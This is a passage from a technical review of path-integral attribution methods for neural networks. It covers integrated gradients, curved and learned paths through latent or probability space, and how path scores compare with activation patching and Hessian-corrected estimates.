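Only the shape of the route matters, not the speed at which the layer travels along it. If the layer moves twice as fast over some stretch, the rate of change in the integral doubles, but the stretch takes half as long. The paths $(t, t^2)$ and $(t^2, t^4)$ trace the same parabola at different speeds, and the score of $h_1$ on the second is

$$\int_0^1 t^4 \cdot 2t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

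the same as on the first. A program can therefore take shorter steps wherever the gradient changes quickly, provided it multiplies each gradient by the movement in that step.

IG-inputs lacks this property because it ignores how fast the units' activations change along the path. If the input moves as $t^2$ instead of $t$, only the spacing of the blends changes, but the IG-inputs scores in the example fall from 1/3 and 1/2 to 1/5 and 1/3.

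In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that, once a path is chosen, the path integral is the only way to divide credit that satisfies their axioms, which include independence of speed. A central assumption is that a unit's score may depend only on its own trace, which is its gradient times its speed at each moment. The proof also needs another output function for which this unit has the same trace and every other unit has a trace of zero. By completeness, the unit must receive the whole change in that other output, which is the integral of its trace.

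The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about traces, which rules out any method that uses interactions directly. Such an output function may also not exist if the path crosses itself. Still, the theorem separates the choice of path from the division of credit along it, so someone who accepts these axioms can change the scores only by changing the path.

### Changing the coordinates

IG satisfies affine scale invariance, so changing a unit's scale or zero point doesn't change the attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) presents this property as especially compelling for attribution because variables often have no natural units or zero.

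A nonlinear change to one unit can change IG's scores because it bends straight lines. If we record the square root of $h_2$ instead of $h_2$, the straight line in the new coordinates is the parabola $(t, t^2)$ in the old ones, so IG now gives 1/3 and 2/3 for the same network and endpoints. Ward and colleagues point out that the Shapley value isn't affected, since a staircase that moves one unit at a time is still a staircase after the change. Path-integrated scores also stay the same if we keep the original curve and just write it in the new coordinates.

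Coordinates that mix several units change the scores even on one and the same curve. On a ring the natural choice is the angle $\theta$ and the distance $r$ from the centre. Gupta and colleagues describe the weekday ring in a similar way, with a number that runs from 0 to 1 around the fitted curve and increases by 1/7 from each day to the next. In polar coordinates the scores are

$$A_\theta = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}\,dt, \qquad A_r = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial r}\,\frac{dr}{dt}\,dt$$

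and they sum to the same change in output as before. As in the half-circle example, the angle gets everything if the path stays on the ring.

Consider a very simple output, $G = h_2$, and a layer that moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$:

| Route | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Radius | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight line | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The scores for $h_1$ and $h_2$ don't depend on the path, because the output contains no interaction between them. In polar coordinates the same output is $r\sin\theta$, which contains an interaction between radius and angle, so their scores change with the path. Whether a network has interactions, and therefore whether the path matters, depends on the coordinates we use to describe its activations.

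Only the angle changes along the ring, so its score equals the whole change in output. The radius scores 0 for every possible output function, including this one, which returns $h_2$. The angle's score of 1 is therefore not evidence that the model uses the angle. We could draw any curve through activation space, define a coordinate that measures position along it, and give that coordinate the entire change.

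The conversion to angle and radius has to happen at every point of the path. In the example, the radial direction at the endpoint $(0,1)$ is the direction of $h_2$. Using the radial and tangential directions from that endpoint for the whole path would attribute the entire change to the radius, even on the quarter circle, where the radius is constant.

Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, describe a similar error in networks that predict a direction, where the angle is the output to be explained and not a coordinate that receives credit. Such a network produces two numbers, and a fixed final step keeps their direction and discards their length. In their example the two numbers are

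$$e^b(\sin a,\; \cos a)$$

so the input $a$ sets the angle and $b$ affects only the length. As the inputs go from $(0,0)$ to $(\pi/2, 1)$, IG on the angle itself gives $b$ a score of 0. Applying IG to the two raw numbers and combining the results at the endpoint gives $b$ about −2.56, although $b$ has no effect on the prediction.

### Reading a disagreement between paths

In their survey of additive attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey treat the path as one of five choices that define a method, alongside the reference point and the meaning of a feature's absence. They write that a disagreement between two paths is "not necessarily an error", because attribution is underdetermined without further assumptions. Their reporting checklist for researchers includes the path and the number of integration steps.

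They also propose a stronger principle, that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices, including the path. Otherwise, they argue, it "reflects the choices, not the model". This is sensible when methods differ in several ways at once, but it is too strong for two paths with the same endpoints. If the units didn't interact, every such path would give the same scores, so a disagreement beyond numerical error shows that units interact somewhere between the two paths. Its size is a weighted sum of those interactions. The disagreement doesn't show which division of credit is better, and the interactions may occur in states the model never enters, such as those near the centre of the weekday ring.

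## Can the path be kept close to states the model really visits?

Training shapes a network's output on inputs like its training data, but on other inputs the output and its gradients can be almost arbitrary. The usual criticism of IG is that much of its straight-line path passes through such inputs. Because of completeness, the gradients there can't change the total attribution, but they can change how it is divided among units.

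Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, describe an image classifier's path that starts at a black image. As the whole photograph brightens evenly, the classifier's response rises quickly and then stays nearly flat for most of the path. They argue that the gradients on the flat stretch are mostly noise, and that the intermediate images may lie close to adversarial examples.

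Researchers often identify this noise by eye, from speckles in the background of a map of pixel scores. But the classifier may respond to those background pixels, in which case the speckles are accurate, so a tidier map isn't necessarily a better explanation.

Two earlier methods bend the path using the classifier's gradients. At each step, Guided IG moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients and leaves the others for later. It tries to minimize the total size of all contributions along the path, which favors cleaner attribution maps, so a cleaner map isn't evidence that the path is better. IG2 constructs the path and the baseline together by changing the image until the classifier represents it much like an example from another class.

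Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* that guided IG also drifts away from natural images. It moves some pixels and freezes others, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together along edges and textures.

### The shortest route across a learned surface

Zaher and colleagues look for natural intermediate images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a colour image from 110,592 numbers to 9,216, called its latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The images the decoder can produce form a curved surface in pixel space, which should lie close to the natural images if the VAE is well trained.

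Manifold IG follows a geodesic, the shortest curve along this surface from the baseline to the image:

1. Encode both images, and place a row of points on the straight line between their codes.
2. Decode every point and compute the energy of the row, where $D$ is the decoder and $T$ the number of steps:

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\bigl\|D(z_{i+1}) - D(z_i)\bigr\|^2$$

3. Keep the two ends fixed and shift the other points by gradient descent to lower $E$, for up to 300 rounds.

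The energy is like that of a chain of springs between successive images, and it is lowest when the images are evenly spaced along the shortest route. The program then applies the ordinary path formula to the decoded images, multiplying the classifier's gradient by the change in each pixel.

The tests compared IG with Manifold IG on photographs of pets and flowers. Infidelity is the squared error from using the scores to predict how the output changes when the image is perturbed. Manifold IG reduced infidelity from 7.65 to 1.86 on pets and from 15.26 to 3.46 on flowers. It also reduced the largest change in the scores after a small change to the image, from 0.87 to 0.17 on pets and from 0.74 to 0.21 on flowers.

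Zaher and colleagues also altered images so that IG's map would resemble the map for a different image. On pet images, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.36 to 0.48 for IG and 0.86 to 0.91 for Manifold IG, depending on the classifier. The comparison is unfair to IG, because the attack targeted it.

The set-up favours Manifold IG in another way. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the original photographs, so the classifiers' data lay on the decoder's surface. They also added black images and white images to the VAE's training data, because it couldn't otherwise reproduce these baselines. This put the black image on the surface, but the images between it and a dog need not resemble any photograph.

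### Guidance in the latent space

Kim and colleagues apply guided IG's rule to latent codes. At each step, their program decodes the current code and computes how strongly the classifier's output depends on each latent number. It then moves the 5% of latent numbers with the weakest influence part of the way towards the target code. After 200 steps, it adds up gradient times change over the pixels of the decoded images.

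Each latent number affects many pixels, so changing a few latent numbers can still change the image coherently. With a perfect VAE, every decoded image would lie on the surface of natural images. Real VAEs don't reproduce even the endpoints exactly, so the program replaces the first and last decoded images with the true baseline and photograph.

To grade the scores, Kim and colleagues restore pixels to an uninformative image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and average the classifier's confidence along the way. This is the insertion score. The deletion score does the same while removing pixels, so lower is better. Their main measure, DiffID, is insertion minus deletion in the reported results. With a ResNet-18 classifier and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the scores were:

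| Method | DiffID |
|---|---|
| IG | 0.154 |
| Manifold IG | 0.163 |
| IG2 | 0.200 |
| Guided IG | 0.253 |
| Manifold-aligned guided IG | 0.267 |

Most of the improvement over IG here comes from guidance, and the latent space adds little. On pets with the same type of classifier, however, guided IG scored 0.363, slightly below IG's 0.379, while the latent version scored 0.464. In the main comparison, the latent version was best in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and IG2 was best in the other.

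Manifold IG did worse than plain IG in eight of those nine. But Kim and colleagues refined its path only twice, so the path probably stayed close to a straight line between the latent codes. Their classifiers were also trained on ordinary photographs. It is hard to say whether geodesics are a poor choice or whether the path in this version was never close to one.

They also checked how natural the intermediate images were. In the ResNet-18 classifier's feature space, 57% of the points on their path fell in the region that real images occupy, compared with 40% for guided IG. The path was designed to stay near natural images, but 43% of its points still fell outside that region. The classifier's average confidence in the explained class along the path was only 5%, compared with 3% for guided IG.

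### A route through the output probabilities

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) define the path in the space of the classifier's predictions, from the actual prediction to one in which all classes are equally probable. They use neither a generative model nor a baseline image.

The probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so if we take their square roots, the squares of those roots sum to 1. Every prediction then becomes a point on a sphere. The route is the arc from the point $a$ of the actual prediction to the point $b$ of complete uncertainty. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the arc is

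$$r(t) = a\cos(t\theta) + e\sin(t\theta)$$

where $e$ is the vector of length 1 at right angles to $a$ that leads towards $b$. The arc is the shortest route under the Fisher-Rao metric, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. With two classes, going from certainty to 50:50, the midpoint gives the first class a probability of 0.85, whereas a straight line would give 0.75.

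To find images that produce these predictions, the program starts from the photograph and changes the pixels step by step to reach the next prediction on the arc. At each step, it solves a large system of equations that accounts for how every change to the image affects the predictions. It also limits the size of each step and penalizes roughness in the image and in the changes to it. The image where the search ends becomes the baseline, even if its prediction isn't completely uncertain.

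Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on six ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.492 on insertion and 0.130 on deletion, compared with 0.415 and 0.178 for IG. Blur IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image, did better on both, with 0.563 and 0.096. The test removed pixels by blurring them, which may have helped Blur IG. FRInGe's clearest advantage was on a version of insertion that also rewards attribution scores whose sizes match the changes in confidence. On that measure, it beat all ten existing methods on five of the six classifiers.

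FRInGe's good results clearly depend on a preference for smooth images, which doesn't come from the geometry of the predictions. In an ablation without the roughness penalties, its ordinary insertion score was below IG's on all six classifiers (0.347 against 0.415 on ResNet-18). It was also slightly below the score of a version that ignored the Fisher-Rao metric when changing the image. All versions followed the same arc of predictions, so the ablation doesn't test the arc itself.

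In one example without Fisher-Rao steps or smoothing, the prediction became much less certain while the picture looked almost the same, as also happens with adversarial examples. So a path can pass through strange inputs even when the predictions along it are sensible.

### Transport from noise

Zhang and colleagues proved that, once a path is fixed, the path integral is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. They chose the path without using the classifier.

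Imagine a flow that gradually turns random noise into natural images. Many flows do this, and Zhang and colleagues pick the one with the lowest average squared speed:

$$\mathcal{A} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|v_t(x_t)\bigr\|^2\,dt$$

Here $v_t$ is the velocity of the flow at time $t$. Following the flow backwards from a photograph leads to one particular noise image, which serves as the baseline. In the ideal flow, every image moves in a straight line at constant speed, so the method is IG with a baseline matched to the photograph. The "geodesic" in the method's name is a shortest path between distributions. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the intermediate images are natural.

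They train a network to approximate the flow, run it backwards from the photograph and then forwards again, and usually collect gradients at 50 points. The resulting paths were only 2.3% longer than a straight line on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 1.1% longer on portraits from CelebA-HQ. A second round of training, meant to straighten the flow, raised the rank correlation between scores from different random seeds from 0.66 to 0.88.

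With ResNet-18 classifiers, the deletion score on CIFAR-10 was 0.456, compared with 0.670 for ordinary IG. On CelebA-HQ the scores were 0.184 and 0.188. The standard deviations were larger than either difference. When Zhang and colleagues gave IG the same noise baseline, IG did slightly better on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. Any benefit therefore seems to come from the baseline, and the remaining curvature of the path hardly matters.

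### Costs and tests

All of these methods end by adding up gradients over pixels. They differ in how they choose the route:

| Method | What defines the route | Where it is chosen | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Pixels with small gradients move first | Input | 2.2 s (IG: 1.0 s) |
| IG2 | Steps towards the representation of a contrasting example | Input | 1.7 s (IG: 1.0 s) |
| Manifold IG | Shortest curve on a VAE's surface | Latent space | 47 s with two rounds (IG: 1.0 s) |
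| Manifold-aligned guided IG | Latent numbers with small gradients move first | Latent space | 5.1 s (IG: 1.0 s) |
| FRInGe | Arc from the prediction to equal probabilities | Output probabilities | 44–319 s (IG: 2–15 s) |
| Transport geodesics | Least-action flow from noise to images | Input | Two runs of a trained flow, plus about 50 gradients |

The first four times are from Kim and colleagues' test on pets. The FRInGe times are from Martino and Tschiatschek, who used different hardware and 300 steps for IG. They also derived a version that lumps all the other classes together and takes less compute.

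Almost all of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of it from scores computed by deleting or restoring pixels. These tests also create unnatural inputs, since a photograph with half of its pixels blurred or replaced by an average colour is no more natural than many points on IG's straight line. If the classifier's behaviour on such images is too unreliable to integrate over, it is odd to use it to decide which method is best.

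Kim and colleagues argue that subtracting deletion from insertion cancels the distortion. But the two tests give the classifier different images, and subtraction removes only the error that both tests share. Martino and Tschiatschek also tuned FRInGe's settings partly on insertion and deletion, using some of the images they later tested it on.

### Natural states don't guarantee natural gradients

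Keeping the path on natural states doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose that all of a layer's natural activations lie on the unit circle, and compare two outputs:

$$G_a = h_2, \qquad G_b = h_2 + k\,(1 - h_1^2 - h_2^2)$$

$G_a$ and $G_b$ are equal everywhere on the circle, so they give the same output for every real input. Along the circle from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, the two units score 0 and 1 for $G_a$, but $k$ and $1-k$ for $G_b$, or 5 and −4 if $k = 5$. The scores differ even though the path stays on the circle, because each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one unit alone, which generally moves the layer off the circle.

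One could keep only the part of the gradient that points along the circle. Both outputs then give scores of 1/3 and 2/3. But $G_a$ doesn't depend on $h_1$, so giving $h_1$ a third of the credit violates the dummy axiom. Scoring the angle instead of the units avoids this, but the angle then gets all the credit whatever the output is, as the previous section showed.

### What a learned path brings with it

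A more general objection is that the explanation now depends on whatever chose the path. If a second network chose it, that network's errors and training data affect the scores. Kim and colleagues tried four VAEs with the same ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet. DiffID, where higher is better, was 0.264 with the VAE from Stable Diffusion 2 but 0.233 with the one from Kandinsky, another image generator. Guided IG, which uses no VAE, scored 0.254. Kandinsky's VAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the four, so accurate reconstructions do not guarantee a good path.

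Using the explained model to set the path makes the reasoning circular. Guided IG uses the model's gradients to set when each pixel changes, then integrates those same gradients to calculate how much each pixel matters, so any oddity in the gradients affects both the path and the attribution.

A defender of learned paths can reply that the straight line is also a choice, and that it ignores the data completely. There is also some evidence that the maps from learned paths depend on the classifier and not only on the decoder. When Kim and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights, their method's scores changed more than IG's did (0.625 against 0.073, where higher means more change). But the decoder may still influence the maps, and two VAEs could get the same DiffID while highlighting different pixels.

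The straight line's assumptions are at least easy to see. A learned path would be easier to trust if several independently trained generators gave the same top-ranked features.

### Curved paths in language models

These four methods assign scores to pixels, and none of their papers uses a path through a language model's hidden activations. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their method to token embeddings but leave testing to future work. FRInGe would need a replacement for its image smoothing, which accounted for much of its performance.

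Language-model researchers already use curved paths. Conductance and IG-inputs follow a curve through the hidden layers, but that curve comes from blended embeddings, and nothing keeps it near natural activations. EAP-GP, a method for finding circuits, adapts its path to the model's gradients. Researchers have also fitted curves to activations, such as those for the days of the week, and moved a model's activations along them, but they did this to steer the model, not to assign credit.

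A fitted curve of this kind could easily be used as the path in the general formula, but it would need an extra piece at each end to connect it to the actual activations. A curve through the average activations for each weekday doesn't pass through the activation for "Thursday" in a particular sentence, just as a VAE doesn't exactly reproduce a particular photograph. In a layer with thousands of units, the extra pieces could account for much of the change in output.

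## Do the scores match the measured effect of changing one component?

Activation patching measures what happens when one component changes. A path score matches that measurement exactly if only that component moves. Suppose unit $i$ goes from its baseline value $h'_i$ to its actual value $h_i$ while the other units keep their actual values. The path formula is then an ordinary integral over one variable:

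$$A_i = \int_{h'_i}^{h_i} \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}(h_1, \dots, s, \dots, h_n)\,ds = G(h) - G(h_1, \dots, h'_i, \dots, h_n)$$

The right-hand side is the drop in the output when patching sets the unit back to its baseline value. If only that unit changes along the path, any difference between its score and this drop comes from approximating the integral numerically. For a component made of many numbers, such as an attention head, completeness ensures that their scores sum to the patching effect, whichever path the numbers take together.

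On a joint path, a unit's score can differ from the patching effect, as it did for the product $h_1h_2$ earlier. The size of the mismatch is easy to work out when the second derivatives of $G$ are constant. Let $d_i = h_i - h'_i$ be the movement of unit $i$, $q_{ij}$ the second derivative of $G$ with respect to units $i$ and $j$, and $E_i$ the drop that patching measures. Attribution patching, which is a one-step estimate of the single-unit integral, gives (counting a drop as positive)

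$$d_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}(h) = E_i + \tfrac12\, q_{ii}\, d_i^2$$

and IG on the joint path gives

$$\text{IG}_i = E_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}\, d_i d_j$$

So attribution patching is inaccurate when the output is nonlinear in the unit's own activation. IG removes that error but subtracts half of the unit's interactions with other units. This is why attribution patching was exact for $h_1h_2$ while IG gave half the effect. For $G = h_1^2$ and a move from 0 to 1, the effect is 1, which IG matches, but attribution patching gives 2.

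Integration doesn't always bring a score closer to the patching effect. In a layer with thousands of units, each unit has thousands of interaction terms and only one term for its own curvature, although the interactions can partly cancel. Whether the interactions or the curvature cause the larger error depends on the network.

### The first ablation tests

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs and an image classifier with 5,484 filters, groups of neurons that look for the same pattern in different places. For each photograph they took the ten highest-scoring filters, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell. They repeated this for other scoring methods, and did a similar test on a network that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The correlations between scores and measured drops were:

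| Method | Image classifier | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Conductance clearly outperformed internal influence, but a single gradient did better than both. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the gradient's advantage an artefact of the test, because switching off filters one by one is much like computing a gradient in one large step.

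They are right about the cause, but calling the result an "artefact" seems too dismissive. Gradient times activation was the better predictor of what happens when one filter is removed. The test is poor only for a method meant to divide up a total.

Conductance was better than gradient times activation at picking out filters that are typical of a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the five highest-scoring filters for each set of labels. Averaged over four sets, these classifiers were right 69% of the time with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%.

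Shrikumar and colleagues changed the test to reset many neurons at once. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they took the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from their values on a black image, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Completeness guarantees a match only when the test resets every neuron in the layer to its baseline value.

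Conductance and gradient times movement were almost equally inaccurate. Their mean errors were 457.9 and 457.3 in the first convolutional layer, and 255.5 and 255.3 in the second. Using 100 steps instead of ten didn't reduce conductance's error, so the error didn't come from using too few steps. DeepLIFT, a faster method that uses fixed rules to pass differences from a reference input back through the network, had lower errors of 422.2 and 145.7 with its default settings.

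The black baseline may explain the tie. In a ReLU network without biases, brightening an image evenly from black scales every activation in proportion, so the gradients stay the same along the path and the two methods give the same scores. With small biases, the scores would still be close. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same result elsewhere.

### A score for the wrong intervention

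The largest direct comparison of path scores with interventions comes from *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which used flyvis, a recurrent network model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows the fly's anatomy. Its roughly 1.5 million connections fall into 604 classes, one for each pair of cell types that connect, and all connections in a class share one adjustable strength. With so few classes, Dhawan could intervene on each one separately, and did so in ten trained versions of the model for two behaviours. These were the response to a moving grating and the reversed response to a grating that swaps light and dark as it moves.

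Each intervention removed the current that one class carries and put something else in its place:

- nothing at all (zero)
- the class's average current on films of gratings moving in other directions (held-out mean)
- its current during the other behaviour, frame by frame (counterfactual)

Dhawan at first also tried the average current on the same film, but that average still carried information about the film.

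The scores come in versions to match. If $w_j$ is the strength of class $j$ and $r_j$ its replacement current, the one-gradient score for a replacement is

$$w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \Bigl\langle \frac{\partial M}{\partial x},\, r_j \Bigr\rangle$$

where $M$ is the output metric and $x$ the current entering the neurons. The matched IG score uses a path on which all 604 strengths grow together from zero while all the replacement currents fade out. This path runs through connection strengths and currents instead of activations, but it is still a joint path. The measured effects come from changing one class at a time.

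The table shows the rank correlations between scores and measured effects and the average share of the 20 most important classes that appear among the 20 highest scores.

| Score | Built for | Tested against | Moving grating | Inverting grating | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.89 | 50% |
| One gradient | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.19 | 0.06 | 49% |
| One gradient | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.88 | 0.86 | 66% |
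| One gradient | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.76 | 57% |
| IG | Zero | Zero | 0.78 | 0.61 | 47% |
| IG | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.12 | 0.01 | 44% |
| IG | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.57 | 0.39 | 51% |
| IG | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.64 | 0.12 | 49% |

For held-out-mean replacement, the matched one-gradient score has an average correlation of 0.872 with the measured effect over the two behaviours, while the score built for zero replacement averages 0.126. The drop makes sense because a connection with a large, nearly constant value has a large effect when it is set to zero but little effect when it is replaced by its mean. A score with a zero baseline doesn't distinguish the two cases.

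The mismatch does much less harm when the goal is to find the most important classes, because it mainly disturbs the order of the others. With the mismatched one-gradient score, a class from the true top 20 still outranks a class from outside it 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched score.

A single gradient also matches the measured effects better than IG in every matched comparison. Numerical error probably doesn't explain this, because the IG scores for the held-out mean typically summed to within about 0.6% of the correct total. The joint path is a more likely explanation. It starts with all 604 classes replaced at once, so the gradients there are computed in a network very different from the one in which Dhawan changed a single class. A separate path for each class would have given the measured effects exactly. These results come from a recurrent model of a fly's eye and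 may not hold for language models.

### When one gradient gets the sign wrong

A single gradient can also fail badly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports this in one of two models that control robots. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and then restored activations from the original instruction in the part of the model that generates movements. Their output metric was the error of the predicted movement against a recorded demonstration.

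The estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects in GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$, which is no better than chance.

The worst errors in $\pi_{0.5}$ came from swapped directions. At four layers, attribution patching predicted that restoring the original activation would raise the error by 0.0002 to 0.0013, but restoring it lowered the error by roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Leaving out the swapped directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25. The two models differ in too many ways to say which feature of $\pi_{0.5}$ is responsible. Wulff and Cangelosi didn't test whether a path integral would have done better.

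### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang studied the errors of attribution patching in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds rather than from the patched component's own activation function. For MLP neurons, the second derivative of the output was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the activation function alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

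This comparison leaves out a factor. If a neuron turns its input $z$ into an activation $a = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2G}{dz^2} = G''(a)\,f'(z)^2 + G'(a)\,f''(z)$$

The activation function contributes $G'(a)f''(z)$, not $f''(z)$ alone. The missing factor $G'(a)$, the output's sensitivity to the neuron, varies a lot between neurons, so we would expect a low correlation anyway.

Their own results suggest that the activation function matters a lot for neurons. Replacing $z$ or $f(z)$ puts the rest of the network in the same state, so the true effect is the same. Yet in Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35% when they patched $z$ and 6% when they patched $f(z)$. The extra error can only come from treating $f$ as a straight line, so it is much better to score neurons by their outputs than by their inputs. Zhang and Wang's argument works better for attention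 heads, whose outputs don't pass through an activation function of their own before joining the rest of the network.

For heads, the median error was only 4% to 7%, but some important failures don't show up in a median. One test used indirect-object identification (IOI), where the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect as 0.174 and ranked it 27th.

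### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series. If patching moves a component's activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, then

$$G(a+\delta) - G(a) = \nabla G \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top Q\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $Q$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The program never has to build this matrix. It computes the gradient, takes its product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result once more, which gives $Q\delta$. The remainder grows with the cube of the distance, so for large changes they split the move into $K$ steps and apply the correction at each one, which reduces the bound on the error by a factor of $K^2$.

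They compared this with IG on single-head paths. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Hessian, one step | Hessian, five steps | Single-head IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
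| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

Five Hessian steps take as many backward passes per head as ten IG steps. With that many backward passes, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the Hessian method was slightly better on the other two.

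Some of the IG errors are hard to reconcile with the identity at the start of this section, which Zhang and Wang state themselves. It implies that the error of single-head IG should approach zero as the steps get smaller. But for Pythia-410M on IOI, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. On the factual tasks, IG and the five-step Hessian method agreed to within half a percentage point, while both were 32% to 64% away from the measured effect. This suggests that both had nearly converged, but to something other than what the patching run measured. Perhaps the attribution methods and the patching run replaced slightly different things.

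This also weakens the claim that the Hessian method beats IG with less than a third of the computation. The claim compares the Hessian method's 18.0% with the 18.5% of 35-step IG, but ten-step IG had already reached 17.3%.

The compute comparison has another problem. Zhang and Wang estimate that single-head IG on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 GPU-days per task, but patching all the heads directly takes only 1,024 forward passes. A Hessian correction for one head takes one forward and two backward passes, which is also more compute than patching that head. The method can only save compute if one calculation covers many heads, as their appendix describes.

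However, one calculation for all heads doesn't isolate any of them. If every head moves at once, the part of the product that belongs to head $i$ is

$$\delta_i^\top (Q\delta)_i = \sum_j \delta_i^\top Q_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

This includes the head's interactions with all the other heads. Adding half of it to the gradient estimate gives, to second order, the head's IG score on the joint path, not its patching effect.

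*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, addresses this explicitly. It flips the signs of the movements at random, so that the interactions cancel on average and only add noise. Its main proposal, though, is to patch a few components and learn from the errors.

This method relies on the errors of attribution patching, which tend to have the same sign within one prompt. For each layer, the program patches a small sample of neurons, with both high and low scores, and takes the median error. It adds this median to the estimate for every neuron it hasn't patched, and uses its remaining measurements to patch the neurons with the highest scores. With 256 measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to patch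 the neurons with the highest scores. It was also lower than the errors of the Hessian methods and single-neuron IG at the settings that Zhang and colleagues tried.

Reusing corrections from earlier prompts is less reliable. For average effects over many prompts, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual questions but increased it by 52% for one model on IOI.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

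All of these tests check whether a score predicts the effect of moving a unit to its baseline value. People also use attributions to predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method can do this reliably if it satisfies completeness and a mild form of linearity, as IG and conductance do.

An example with one unit shows how a score can differ from the effect of a small change. Suppose the unit's activation $h$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 on the actual input. Let one output be $G_a = h$, and let another, $G_b$, start at 0, rise with slope 3 until $h = \tfrac12$, and then fall with slope 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness gives the unit a score of 1 in both cases. But raising $h$ slightly above 1 would increase $G_a$ and reduce $G_b$.

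The theorem generalizes this. For any behaviour of the output near a feature's actual value, and any score for that feature, some model has both, provided the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood and the class of possible models is rich enough. So in the worst case, someone who sees only the score can't do better than random guessing at whether the output would rise or fall when the feature changes, or whether it would change at all. One can answer these questions from the gradient if the change is small enough.

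The theorem is consistent with the single-unit identity. Patching the unit from 1 back to 0 lowers both outputs in the example by 1, as the score indicates, and the theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the baseline to be outside the neighbourhood. Activation patching has the same problem as path integrals. It also gives 1 for both outputs, so the result doesn't show the effect of a small change near $h = 1$.

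Joint paths have an additional ambiguity that the theorem doesn't address. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the outputs $h_1h_2$ and $\tfrac12(h_1 + h_2)$ both give IG scores of 1/2 for each unit. Setting $h_1$ to 0 lowers the first output by 1 and the second by 1/2, so here the score doesn't determine even the effect of moving one unit to its baseline.

A worst-case result does not show how scores behave in ordinary trained networks, and the problem disappears for a layer whose output is linear in its units. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed single input features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the result. IG was close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than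 chance on images. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on hidden units.

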